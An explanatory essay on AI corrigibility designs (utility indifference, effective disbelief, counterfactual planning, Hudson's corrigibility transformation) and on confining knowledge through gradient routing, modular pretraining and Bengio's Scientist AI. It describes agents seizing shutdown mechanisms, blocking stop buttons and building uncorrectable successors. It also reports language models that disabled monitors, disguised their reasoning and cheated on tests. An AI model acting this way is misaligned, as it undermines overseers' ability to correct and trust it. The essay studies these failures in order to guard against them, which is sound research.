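*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) starts with an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person ready to set off explosives that would destroy it if it turns against people. A very capable AI would first take control of the explosives or the person. If it didn't care whether the explosives went off, it would have no reason to take control, since doing so would only complicate its plan.

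The designers can't simply make being blown up worth as much to the AI as a successful rebellion, because they don't know how much it values rebellion. Armstrong's correction doesn't require them to know. Suppose the detonator's signal passes through a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, which almost always lets it through (X = 1) but occasionally blocks it (X = 0). Let u be the AI's utility function, which gives every outcome a number. For any history leading up to X, write U₁ for the AI's expected utility if X = 1 and U₀ for its expected utility if X = 0. The designers leave u alone when X = 0, and when X = 1 they replace it with:

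v = u − U₁ + U₀

The correction subtracts the value the AI expected if the signal got through and adds the value it expected if the signal failed. If those values are 0 and 50, the correction adds 50 to every outcome in which the signal gets through. The AI then expects 50 either way, so before X it makes the same decisions however likely the explosives are to work.

Armstrong prefers a quantum event to a coin toss because the quantum event's probability stays fixed as the AI learns more. If the AI worked out in advance that the signal was certain to get through, U₀ would be the expected utility of an impossible outcome, and computing it would mean dividing zero by zero.

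### Effective disbelief

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a simpler method with a similar result. They call an event unriggable if the agent cannot change its probability. Let Z be such an event and R the agent's ordinary reward. The designers replace R with R′, which equals a constant c if Z occurs and R otherwise. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent with accurate beliefs that maximizes R′ behaves the same way as an agent that maximizes R while acting as if Z were impossible. This is effective disbelief, because the agent acts as if Z could not happen but still assigns Z its true probability.

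The proof takes a few lines. Write π for a policy, a complete plan of what to do in each situation. The expected reward of a policy is:

E[R′ | π] = P(Z) · c + P(not Z) · E[R | not Z, π]

Since the agent cannot affect Z, P(Z) and P(not Z) are the same for every policy. The first term therefore adds the same amount to every policy's score. The second term multiplies E[R | not Z, π] by P(not Z), which is positive provided that Z is not certain. The best policy is therefore the one with the highest E[R | not Z, π], and an agent that had ruled Z out would choose the same one.

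A delivery robot, for example, might estimate a 90 per cent chance of rain. It scores 10 for a dry delivery and 0 for a wet one. It can take a waterproof cover, which keeps the goods dry but lowers its score by 2.

| Reward | Takes the cover | Leaves it behind |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| Constant c whenever it rains | 0.9c + 0.1 × 8 = 0.9c + 0.8 | 0.9c + 0.1 × 10 = 0.9c + 1 |

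The robot takes the cover with the ordinary reward but leaves it behind with the constant, even though it still reports a 90 per cent chance of rain. If p is the probability of rain, leaving the cover behind is better by 2(1 − p), so it is the better choice unless rain is certain. Researchers could change the robot's forecast from 90 per cent to 20 or 99 without changing its choice, so the forecast is action-inert for this decision.

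The robot states a belief and acts as if it were false, like the man who went out for an ice cream. Nobody knows for certain why the man's conviction did not keep him indoors, but the robot's designers know why its forecast has no effect, because they wrote the reward. The two cases also differ in that the robot's belief is accurate and the man's was false.

The robot's case is a pure example of the motivational view. It believes rain is likely but has nothing at stake if rain comes. If its owner restored the ordinary reward, a robot that plans from its forecast would take the cover on the next trip, while one with a planted belief that rain is impossible would still leave it behind. Until the reward changes, the two make the same choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) makes the general point that observation cannot distinguish an agent with beliefs about the state of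 the world from one whose preferences vary with that state. The man at the kiosk would fit the robot's pattern only if he didn't care what would happen to him if the agents were real.

Whether the robot gives an honest forecast also depends on how the designers reward it. Suppose the robot chose its forecast to maximize R′, and R′ rewarded accuracy only on dry days. Its best forecast would then be a 0 per cent chance of rain. To get the robot's actual estimate, the designers would have to reward accuracy whatever the weather or read the forecast directly from the robot's model of the world.

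Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which effective disbelief is useful, unlike the case of a delivery robot that ignores rain. A robot at a concert is meant to give wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. It earns 1 for each drink. Staff check 1 per cent of the people it has assessed, correct any wrong decisions and fine the robot 1 for each one. With this reward, the robot gives everybody a wristband so that it can serve more drinks, earning 0.99 per person on average, compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

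The remedy is to count the robot's rewards and fines only when staff check. The robot knows that a check is unlikely but acts as if one were certain. In a check, staff would take back any undeserved wristband, so handing one out could only lead to a fine. The robot therefore gives wristbands only to people it thinks are old enough.

### Learning in one world and planning in another

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, changes the world in which the agent plans. The design works as follows:

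1. In the "learning world", which stands for the real one, the agent records what happens and learns to predict it.
2. At each step, it uses those predictions to construct a "planning world", which the designers have deliberately made different from the real one.
3. It works out the best action in the planning world and performs that action in the real world.

One of Holtman's agents has an emergency stop button that, when pressed in the real world, makes the agent do nothing from then on. In the planning world, people can press the button, but it has no effect. The agent may correctly predict that someone is about to press it, but it plans as if it would carry on working afterwards, so it has no direct reason to stop them.

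In another design, by Holtman, people can correct the agent's reward function through an input terminal. Suppose the agent can either make 10 paperclips, for a reward of 10, or use the terminal to give itself a reward function that yields 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at every step. An agent that plans with an accurate model of the world takes over the terminal. Holtman's agent makes paperclips, because it plans with a model in which the current reward function stays in force whatever anyone enters. When people do enter a correction, the agent adopts it at the next step.

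This is close to a literal version of Sass's two sets of books, though Holtman does not make the comparison. The agent keeps one accurate book but acts by the other. Unlike the patient's two realities, the planning world is a new copy of the agent's best predictions at each step, with only the designers' changes. What the agent learns about paperclips therefore affects its actions at once, and only its beliefs about the stop button or the terminal are walled off. A patient who keeps a delusion out of everyday life also differs from the agent in acting by the more accurate book.

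The delivery robot could use the same method, planning each trip in a copy of its world without rain. In that copy, leaving the cover behind is worth 10 and taking it is worth 8. The robot's actual forecast would still be a 90 per cent chance of rain.

A robot that plans as if it will not rain can behave differently from one that receives a constant reward whenever it rains. Suppose that it rains exactly when a storm front arrives, and that the front also brings strong wind. With the constant reward, the robot's actions affect its reward only on dry days, when there is no wind, so it does not tie down its load. With Holtman's method, the designers can remove the rain from the robot's planning but keep the front, so the robot still expects wind and ties the load down. The constant reward does not give them this choice, because it makes the robot ignore everything that comes only with rain.

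### When the agent can influence the event

The theorem on effective disbelief fails if the agent thinks it can affect Z. Suppose the robot carries no cover and can choose between a route with a 90 per cent chance of rain and one with a 50 per cent chance. If c is 0, the routes are worth 1 and 5 respectively, so it takes the second. If c is 20, they are worth 19 and 15, so it takes the first, where rain is more likely. Because the theorem depends on what the agent believes about its influence, Armstrong and O'Rourke require designers to use the agent's own probabilities, even where these are wrong.

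Armstrong's correction removes the preference for either outcome, but it can go wrong in another way if designers apply it to the shutdown command itself, with no independent random event in between. The agent could buy a lottery ticket and build a device that shuts it down unless the ticket wins. It would then keep running only if it had won, and the correction would make being shut down worth as much as winning. To the agent, a one-in-a-million chance of a prize worth 1,000 would be worth 1,000 instead of 0.001. A random event that the agent cannot influence blocks this particular scheme.

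An agent can also make terrible bets without influencing anything. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent with effective disbelief would bet against the event at any odds. Suppose someone offers to pay the delivery robot 10p if the day stays dry, provided the robot pays £1,000 if it rains. The robot accepts, because it receives the same reward in rain however much it owes. Its owner loses about £900 on average. A robot that plans as if rain were impossible would accept the same bet.

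### What remains in the agent's model

An agent designed to act as if an event will not happen may still respond to the event if the designers define it too narrowly. Suppose they define "rain" by a gauge at the depot, so the robot acts as if the gauge will stay dry. On 30 per cent of the days when the gauge stays dry, it rains along the delivery route. Given a dry gauge, taking the cover is worth 8 and leaving it behind is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the robot takes the cover. This is a leak, because the designers meant the robot to ignore the weather, but rain that the gauge misses still affects its choice.

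The same problem arises with the explosives. The person with the detonator might also be able to cut the power or call for help, so an AI indifferent only to the explosives would still have reason to hide its plans from that person.

Holtman describes a subtler case, in which an agent with no direct reason to control its stop button gets an indirect one from people's belief that the button works. An agent rewarded for making paperclips might consider threatening people unless they help. The button does nothing in the planning world, but if the agent has modelled people well, the people there still think it works. The agent may predict that its threats will be more effective if it first blocks people's access to the button, and it would then block their access in the real world.

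Similarly, an agent indifferent to the signal from its input terminal may still take the terminal apart for scrap metal. Holtman suggests keeping the terminal far from the factory and providing a more accessible source of metal nearby.

Altering the planning world can also change how the people in it behave. In earlier simulations that Holtman cites, people in the planning world physically attacked the agent because their input terminal did not work. An agent that plans for such an attack could take precautions in the real world against people who have a working terminal and no reason to attack.

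In the forum post *AI caught by a module that counterfactually doesn't exist*, Armstrong proposed a test for dangerous AIs that relies on the AI acting as if the test had no effect. A module predicts whether the world's stock markets would keep functioning if the module did nothing, and switches the AI off if they would not. A dangerous AI that took the module into account would keep the markets running to avoid being switched off. If it acts as if the module did nothing, it won't take that precaution, and the module will switch it off. Armstrong warns that this works only as a final check. If developers repeatedly used it to select AIs, they would select for preserving stock markets, which is a poor proxy for safety.

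A commenter on *The germ of an idea*, another of Armstrong's posts, objected to this kind of design. An AI that cannot take a penalty into account might still predict how a similar AI without that limitation would act, and notice how helpful that would be. Whether this defeats the design depends on the AI's goal. An ideal agent has no reason to copy the helpful action if the action scores no better under the goal its designers actually gave it, but a learned system that imitates successful agents might copy the action anyway.

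### Successors and retraining

Armstrong expected that an AI that redesigns itself would usually keep its indifference, but described two ways this could go wrong. Another agent might threaten to destroy any AI with such a utility function, which would give the AI a reason to drop its indifference. Or the AI might keep the correction but change its other values in ways that defeat the correction's purpose.

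Armstrong and O'Rourke point out a related weakness in a method for switching an agent from one reward to another. To stop the agent from preparing for the change, designers give it a one-off compensation for the reward it will lose. Deleting this compensation would not change the agent's expected reward, so the agent has no reason to keep it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest adjusting the compensation slightly so that deleting it would lower the agent's expected reward.

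Holtman's agent might build a second agent to help it. The first agent is unlikely to give the second a stop button, because a stop button would not help the second agent make paperclips in the planning world. A separate safeguard stops the first agent when it expects to become too effective, including through help from any agent it builds. But if the second agent is already running when the safeguard acts, the second agent keeps running. Holtman calls the general problem unsolved.

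Ordinary retraining could undo effective disbelief more simply. Suppose an engineer retrains the delivery robot to handle parcels better, using the customer's actual payments in all weathers. If the new training omits the constant reward for rain, the forecast begins to affect the robot's choice of cover. The forecast could stay at 90 per cent throughout, so checking the robot's beliefs would not reveal the change.

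### When the event happens, and why not to plant a false belief

If the event happens, the agent is unprepared for it. With the constant reward, every action earns c once the delivery robot is certain that it is raining, so the robot also has no reason to prefer delivering the parcel to leaving it in the road. Armstrong's correction has a milder effect because it adds the same amount to every outcome in the rain, which preserves the differences between them. The robot would still leave its cover behind, but it would head for shelter when the rain began. The problem does not arise in the explosives example, because an AI that has been blown up has no further decisions to make.

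Since an agent with effective disbelief behaves as if it held a false belief, designers could plant the false belief instead. Some discussions on LessWrong argue against this because a false belief could lead the agent to other false beliefs. A robot certain that it never rains would have to find another explanation for wet streets and umbrellas. It might conclude that its camera was faulty or its weather service dishonest, and then distrust them about traffic and wind too. In *The germ of an idea*, Armstrong replies that indifference is often equivalent to having incorrect beliefs, "but less fragile than that".

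A planted certainty can also fail when the supposedly impossible event happens. The usual formula for updating on Z divides by the probability of Z, which is zero for such an agent. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) notes that this update is undefined in standard probability theory, and uses a theory of conditional probability that avoids the problem. An agent with effective disbelief can update normally when it rains, because it always considered rain likely.

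Armstrong's reply is right about the agent's beliefs, but the theorem limits how much accurate beliefs can improve its behaviour. As long as the reward stays the same and some chance of a dry day remains, the robot that expects rain makes the same choices as the one that rules it out. Both leave the cover behind and accept the ruinous bet. The accurate belief helps with tasks outside the altered reward, such as warning the owner about the weather, and the robot can act on it if the designers restore the ordinary reward.

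### Tests in learned agents

Researchers have recently tested related designs in learned agents, but nobody seems to have published a test of effective disbelief itself. The closest is *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), which aims to make agents accept shutdown and changes to their goals. Suppose a direct route to a target is worth 10 to an agent that refuses to shut down but only 5 to one that accepts, because it may be shut down before it arrives. A detour to disable the shutdown signal is worth 9. Hudson's method gives the agent the option of refusing without penalty, then scores every route as though the agent had refused, with a small bonus for accepting. The best choice is now to take the direct route and accept shutdown, which scores 10 plus the bonus. The agent picks its route as if it would refuse shutdown, but it accepts if asked.

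In a simple grid world, agents trained this way usually did what Hudson intended, while agents trained by standard methods almost never did. In a second grid world, agents trained this way also came closest to the intended behaviour, though agents given large rewards for accepting changes did about as well.

Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it saw them planning to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so in 73.4 per cent of trials. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, this fell to 1.0 per cent. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 to 0.1 per cent. The models still cheated about 92 per cent of the time, which is consistent with the design because it leaves the original goal in place. But Hudson only described the new goal in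 the prompt and did not train the models on it, so the result shows that they can follow such a description but is little evidence about whether a trained-in separation between belief and action would last.

Hudson extends the method to successors by also letting the agent refuse changes to them, and by penalizing it for creating any that would resist correction. The proof assumes that the designers already know which actions create such agents. Hudson suggests that a rough list of these actions might be enough in the short term, for instance one that includes training a network on an unsafe goal.

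*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes agents that Cullen and colleagues trained in 2026 to be neutral about how long they keep running. The agents move around a grid collecting coins, and can press a button that makes the game longer. Training rewarded them for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, and for making each length of game equally likely. They learned to do both almost perfectly.

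Thorstad objects that such an agent ignores its own influence on how long it runs. He compares it to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off not having paid their taxes. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100. An agent that always extends the game collects 100, while a neutral agent averages 50.5. The neutral agent loses coins because of the wall, just as the delivery robot's parcels get wet because of it. The measure of usefulness still gives both agents a perfect score, because it compares each one only with the best possible play for the same length of game. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

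*Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, lists five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, not prevent anyone from pressing it, not cause anyone to press it, ensure that any agents it creates also accept correction, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that maximizing a single reward cannot satisfy all five in every environment of a broad class. This result is consistent with the theorem on effective disbelief, which concerns one event that the agent cannot influence, but it means that designers cannot expect to get every kind of safe behaviour by choosing the right constant.

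To test effective disbelief directly, researchers could train a delivery agent with the constant reward for rain, and separately train it to forecast accurately in all weathers. They could then raise and lower its internal estimate of rain and see whether it ever takes the cover. The agent would learn slowly, because it learns nothing about the cover from rainy trips. At a 90 per cent chance of rain, one trip in ten provides useful feedback, and leaving the cover behind is better by only 0.2 on average. At 99.9 per cent, one trip in a thousand provides useful feedback, and the average advantage is 0.002. An ideal agent would still leave the cover behind, but a trained one could easily learn to take it, and its designers would need many trials to notice.

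## Designs that confine knowledge to one part of a system

Only the delivery robot's reward keeps its forecast of rain from affecting its choices, so changing the reward can bring the forecast back into use. Developers can instead build the barrier into the system's structure. They can train a model to store its knowledge of a subject in a separate set of weights that they can later delete. Or they can put all the knowledge in a component that only answers questions, and let a different component choose the actions.

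Most research on confining knowledge to separate weights concerns knowledge that is true but can be used to cause harm. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that knowledge of virology can help one person create a vaccine and another design a pathogen.

### Steering knowledge into chosen weights

A network normally learns from a piece of text in two passes. In the forward pass it predicts the text, and in the backward pass the training program computes a gradient for every weight, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiplied these gradients by a mask that depends on the text, so that only a chosen part of the network learns from it. The mask is 1 for weights in that part and 0 for the rest. The whole network is still used to make the prediction.

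They first tried this on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. They used the digits 0 to 4 to train only the first half of those numbers, and 5 to 9 to train only the second half. A separate decoder, given only the second half, could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image each time for 0 to 4. Without routing, a code learned from five of the digits also works well for the other five, so this separation does not happen by itself.

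Cloud and colleagues routed a single word, "California", to one number in a language model's internal activity. After training, that number was also closely associated with the unrouted words "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". The researchers call this absorption. Once part of a network begins to specialize in a subject, related texts tend to activate that part and so train it further. Absorption matters because nobody can label every dangerous document, and it could help confine knowledge from the unlabeled ones.

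To remove knowledge, Cloud and colleagues added new neurons to some layers, trained the model so that marked text mainly changed those neurons, and then deleted them. They also applied routing to behaviour, training an agent in a grid world to seek two kinds of square, diamonds and ghosts. Deleting the part that had learned about ghosts steered the agent towards the diamonds.

In a talk also called *Gradient Routing*, one of the method's developers explained that penalizing a model for showing a capability can teach it to keep the capability without showing it. The developers therefore let the model learn the capability, and they control which part of the model learns it.

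The obvious alternative is to leave the unwanted text out of the training data. This works very well if the labels are good, but good labels are expensive. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier that catches 98 per cent of hazardous biology text. Only 44 per cent of what it flags is hazardous, and using it would discard over 8 per cent of the training data. The model would still learn from any hazardous document the classifier missed, just as it does from the rest of the data.

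### Removing a language and removing biology

Shilov and colleagues, working with Anthropic, developed a version of gradient routing called selective gradient masking. It reserves a small share of the weights in every layer for knowledge of the subject to be removed, and it treats each of three kinds of text differently.

| Text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
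| Labelled as the subject to remove | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as safe | General weights only | General weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero. The general weights have already been trained to work without them, which should limit the damage.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed the Spanish from the model. To imitate a poor classifier, they left 20 per cent of the Spanish training text unlabelled, or 144 million tokens (words or parts of words). After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The researchers call the ratio of these numbers leakage, which here is 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000, or about 0.7 per cent. Data filtering always has 100 per cent leakage,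 because the model trains on every missed document as usual. Although the largest model tested was tiny by current standards, leakage was lower in larger models. It measures how much knowledge reached the general weights, but does not show whether that knowledge changes anything the model does.

Masking has an advantage over filtering only when some labels are wrong, as they were in a second experiment, on Wikipedia. There the aim was to remove knowledge of biology, using labels from Wikipedia's own automatic classifier. Articles on medicine and chemistry also contain some biology, so the researchers compared masking with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model, and better at the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered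 one. Its general knowledge was about that of an ordinary model given 5 or 6 per cent less training.

Knowledge that developers suppress after training often returns with a little further training. The masked model relearned slowly, needing 350 steps of training on biology to match an ordinary model. The strictly filtered model also needed 350, and the weakly filtered model needed 325. The masked model may have resisted relearning partly because it was weaker overall. In the later stages, it relearned similarly to a weakly filtered model that the researchers had stopped training early, at the same level of general knowledge.

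*Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports worse results for a related method, which sent repeated texts to one group of neurons and all other texts to another. The model was worse than an ordinary one even before the researchers removed anything, and removing the first group did more damage to its other predictions as training went on. The rest of a network can therefore come to depend on knowledge that is stored in one place. Training the general weights on their own, as Shilov and colleagues do, probably reduces this dependence. Memorized sentences may also be harder to separate from ordinary language than knowledge of biology is.

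### One model with several switches

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Each layer has a large general part, which is always on, and a small module for each restricted subject. A virology text passes through the general part and the virology module, and always trains the module. Developers can switch each module on or off for different users, so one training run with four modules gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

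The researchers score a model by its compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same accuracy at predicting text. A model that scores 0.6 predicts as well as an ordinary one did 60 per cent of the way through training. The table gives their results for children's stories sorted by topic.

| Stories | Separate filtered models | One model with modules |
|---|---|---|
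| General | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Topics kept | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| A removed topic (stories about a deadline) | 0.65 | 0.61 |

A model trained on data without stories about the removed topic still scored 0.65 on that topic, because predicting a story about a deadline mostly takes ordinary English. A score of 0.61 after removal therefore doesn't show that most of the knowledge survived. The filtered model's score is a better standard for complete removal than zero.

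Roland and colleagues then trained a model with 800 million weights on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. It matched filtering on both kept and removed subjects while using a fifth of the training compute, because filtering needed five separate models. When only half of the training data had labels, the removed subjects scored 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. Absorption would explain the difference, but the researchers have not confirmed this. Removal worked better in larger models, up to 5 billion weights, though they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

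The separation is deliberately incomplete. In the experiment with four subjects, the general weights also learned from about half of the batches of restricted text. This makes the model better at the subject when the module is on, but leaves more knowledge of the subject in the model when it is off. The tests measured how well the models predict text, not what they can do. Nobody knows how well the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its production models.

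Each of these modules holds a whole subject, learned from about 40 million tokens, but the purchasing agent's news about one factory is a single fact. Roland and colleagues mention a method by Ghosal and colleagues that would suit that case better because it isolates many individual facts, but its developers tested it at only one model size.

### A predictor with no goals of its own

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different separation, between knowledge and goals. Their "Scientist AI" would know as much as possible about the world but have no goals, and would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. In June 2025, Bengio launched an organization called LawZero to develop the system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine article from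 November 2026, describes the system as still to be built.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues treat agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and available actions. They aim for a system with high intelligence but limited goals and actions.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that first sorts every record in the training data into one of two forms. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. "The factory has closed" would become "The supplier wrote on 3 March that its factory had closed", and the predictor would separately assign a probability to the factory having closed. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's claim that its product is safe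 enters the data as something the company said, not as proof that the product is safe.

If someone flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would tend to repeat them. Scientist AI should instead learn more about the people who make such claims. The format would also help with the purchasing agent's note that said "factory closed" but left out "exercise", because the record would keep the claim attached to its source.

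The predictor could learn only what people say, since most of its data are statements people have made. To prevent this, whenever a record contains a claim, the system must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations for why someone made it. This trains the predictor to estimate truth even on subjects with few recorded facts. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that experiments still have to show whether the predictor generalizes as they hope.

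The predictor's training separates knowing from acting. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who wants to forecast a World Cup match correctly, and could do so by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A predictor rewarded for how its forecasts turn out after people have read them could also learn to make its forecasts come true. Bengio and colleagues therefore train their predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what its answers bring about, a condition they call consequence-invariance. The predictor can still estimate the consequences of an action, including the publication of one of its own answers.

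A separate program, the scaffold, controls the release of answers. It queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer, and compares the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the probability is 3 per cent with the answer and 1 per cent without it, the log-odds increase by ln(0.03/0.97) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 1.1, so a scaffold with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer.

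Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the risk of the harm too far even with this check in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Before training, R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any one level of error. C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. But nobody can currently calculate either number, so the bound is only as convincing as the reasons to think both are small.

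The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper offers this calculation only as an illustration and doesn't assume independence. Independence would be a bad assumption because one wrong generalization, such as that flattery is always harmless, could produce thousands of similar mistakes.

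### An agent built around the predictor

The main objection is that a predictor without goals can easily be made part of an agent that has them. A short program could list possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve some goal, and carry out the best one. For example, if the predictor gives a 90 per cent chance that a supplier's factory has closed, that estimate affects no orders while the predictor is only used to answer questions, but it determines where the order goes once a program uses the predictor to choose the supplier most likely to deliver.

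Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not stop anyone from using the predictor in an agent, and they leave the safety of such agents to future work. They say that any goals should be written in explicit code that people can audit, and that the predictor should check each proposed action for harm. *AI Safety* describes an agent that proposes to install a software patch while the predictor forecasts the consequences. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the predictor could in principle guard any agent, however its developers built it. For public use, Fornasiere and colleagues would also block questions about what an agent would do, since a user could get an expert chemist's plan by asking what the chemist would do next.

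Explicit goals are an improvement, because an auditor can read a goal in code but not in a network's weights. But an agent that searches through many plans puts more pressure on the check than a user who asks one question. If the predictor wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000, an agent that submits 5,000 harmful plans will get about five through, even if neither is trying to deceive anyone. Bengio and colleagues say that defining harm well enough to withstand this kind of pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They don't think their definition has to be that good, since only the check and their analysis use it, but an attached agent would put that pressure on the check.

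### Three ways a boundary can fail

The explanations of double bookkeeping, and the evidence on when patients act, suggest three ways information can cross a boundary. A new goal may make the information useful, one task may need information from both sides, or the information may affect behaviour indirectly, through avoidance or omission. The table compares how well the designs should prevent each one. These comparisons are inferences, because nobody has tested the designs this way.

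| Design | New goal | Task that needs both sides | Avoidance or omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module deleted | Rules out use of anything stored only there | Makes rarer | Makes rarer |
| Module switched on | Does not prevent | Does not prevent | Does not prevent |
| Predictor that only answers questions | Makes rarer | Does not prevent | Makes rarer |
| Agent that uses the predictor as a check | Makes harmful uses rarer | Does not prevent | Does not prevent |

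Deletion is the most robust to a change of goal. A new reward can undo effective disbelief, and a prompt tag can restore a belief tied to it, but no reward can restore deleted weights. A new reward could still lead the model to use whatever its general weights learned about the subject, to look the subject up, or to work some of it out from related subjects it still knows. Researchers could measure how much knowledge survived by giving the same new reward and further training to the edited model and to one that was never trained on the text. If the edited model improves faster, it kept some of the knowledge. Roland and colleagues ran a small version of this test without a new goal. They trained both kinds of model on about half a million tokens of the removed subject, and the two recovered to a similar extent. The researchers expect far more training to partly restore the subject even in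 a model whose original training data excluded it.

If the developers keep the module and only switch it off, the separation depends on who can switch it back on. Changing the module's contribution from zero to one fully restores knowledge of the subject, so an agent that could edit its own settings could undo the separation without any training.

A new goal reaches the predictor through the program around it. Researchers could keep the predictor fixed, give the program different goals, and count how many harmful plans pass the check as the agent proposes more plans. A check that ruled out the failure would let no harmful plans through, however many the agent proposed.

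Unlike a walled-off belief, the knowledge in these modules is available for every purpose when the module is on and for none when it is off. Tasks that combine fields show this difference. Suppose a hospital asks a model to redesign its ventilation to limit the spread of a virus. If the virology module is off, the answer will be poor unless someone pastes the missing virology into the prompt. If the module is on, every layer adds its output to that of the general part, and later layers can use the result for anything.

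A developer who wanted the purchasing agent to use the factory's closure in forecasts but not in orders could turn a module on for forecasting and off for ordering. But if the agent reads its own forecast before ordering, it will learn of the closure from the text. To measure this effect, the developer could keep the module off, give the agent some forecasts written with the module on and others that leave out the closure, and compare the orders it places after reading each kind.

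The predictor has no barrier of this kind, because the harm check needs the knowledge that the scaffold may withhold. It still needs to distinguish facts from claims when a question involves both, such as which suppliers tend to announce closures that never happen. Researchers could test this by adding 1,000 copies of one unsupported claim, all from the same source, to the training data. The predictor should become more confident that the source makes the claim, but hardly more confident that the claim is true.

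Indirect effects are the hardest to detect, as they were in patients whose families saw only that they stayed at home. A model without its virology module might leave an infection risk out of its travel advice, or change the subject when a question comes close to virology. Roland and colleagues found that deleting a module mostly affects the prediction of a small number of specialist words. That is reassuring, but a measure of word prediction would not show whether a warning was missing. Researchers would need to give the edited model, a filtered model and a complete model ordinary tasks close to the removed subject, then count each model's omissions and refusals. A filtered model may also omit the warning because it never learned about the risk, so only a difference between the edited and filtered models would point to a trace of the removed knowledge.

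One such test is easy when the module stays in place, because researchers can run the same prompt with the module on and off and compare what the model does. This comparison defines an action-inert representation. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a forum post, adds that developers could monitor when a model uses the confined knowledge. Activity in the module would show that it contributed to an answer, but not that the answer would have been different without it.

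Scientist AI can reveal information by refusing to answer. Suppose an employee asks which of ten suppliers the company will drop. If the system gives nine of them a 3 per cent chance and withholds its answer about the tenth, the employee can guess that the tenth will be dropped. The check compares the harm from answering with the harm from staying silent, so if silence reveals as much as an answer would, answering adds no harm and the scaffold releases the answer. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious choice, and say that cases where it isn't need a separate analysis.

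An accurate forecast can also steer events. If the predictor forecasts that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. If it forecasts that the bank is safe, they may leave their money there. Either forecast would come true. The design leaves the choice between such forecasts to the scaffold, which must follow a stated rule, such as preferring the one with the lower risk of harm. Accuracy scores could not reveal a predictor that favoured one outcome. Researchers would have to have it predict what would happen after each possible forecast, apply the rule themselves, and check whether the forecasts it released favour one outcome more often than the rule explains.
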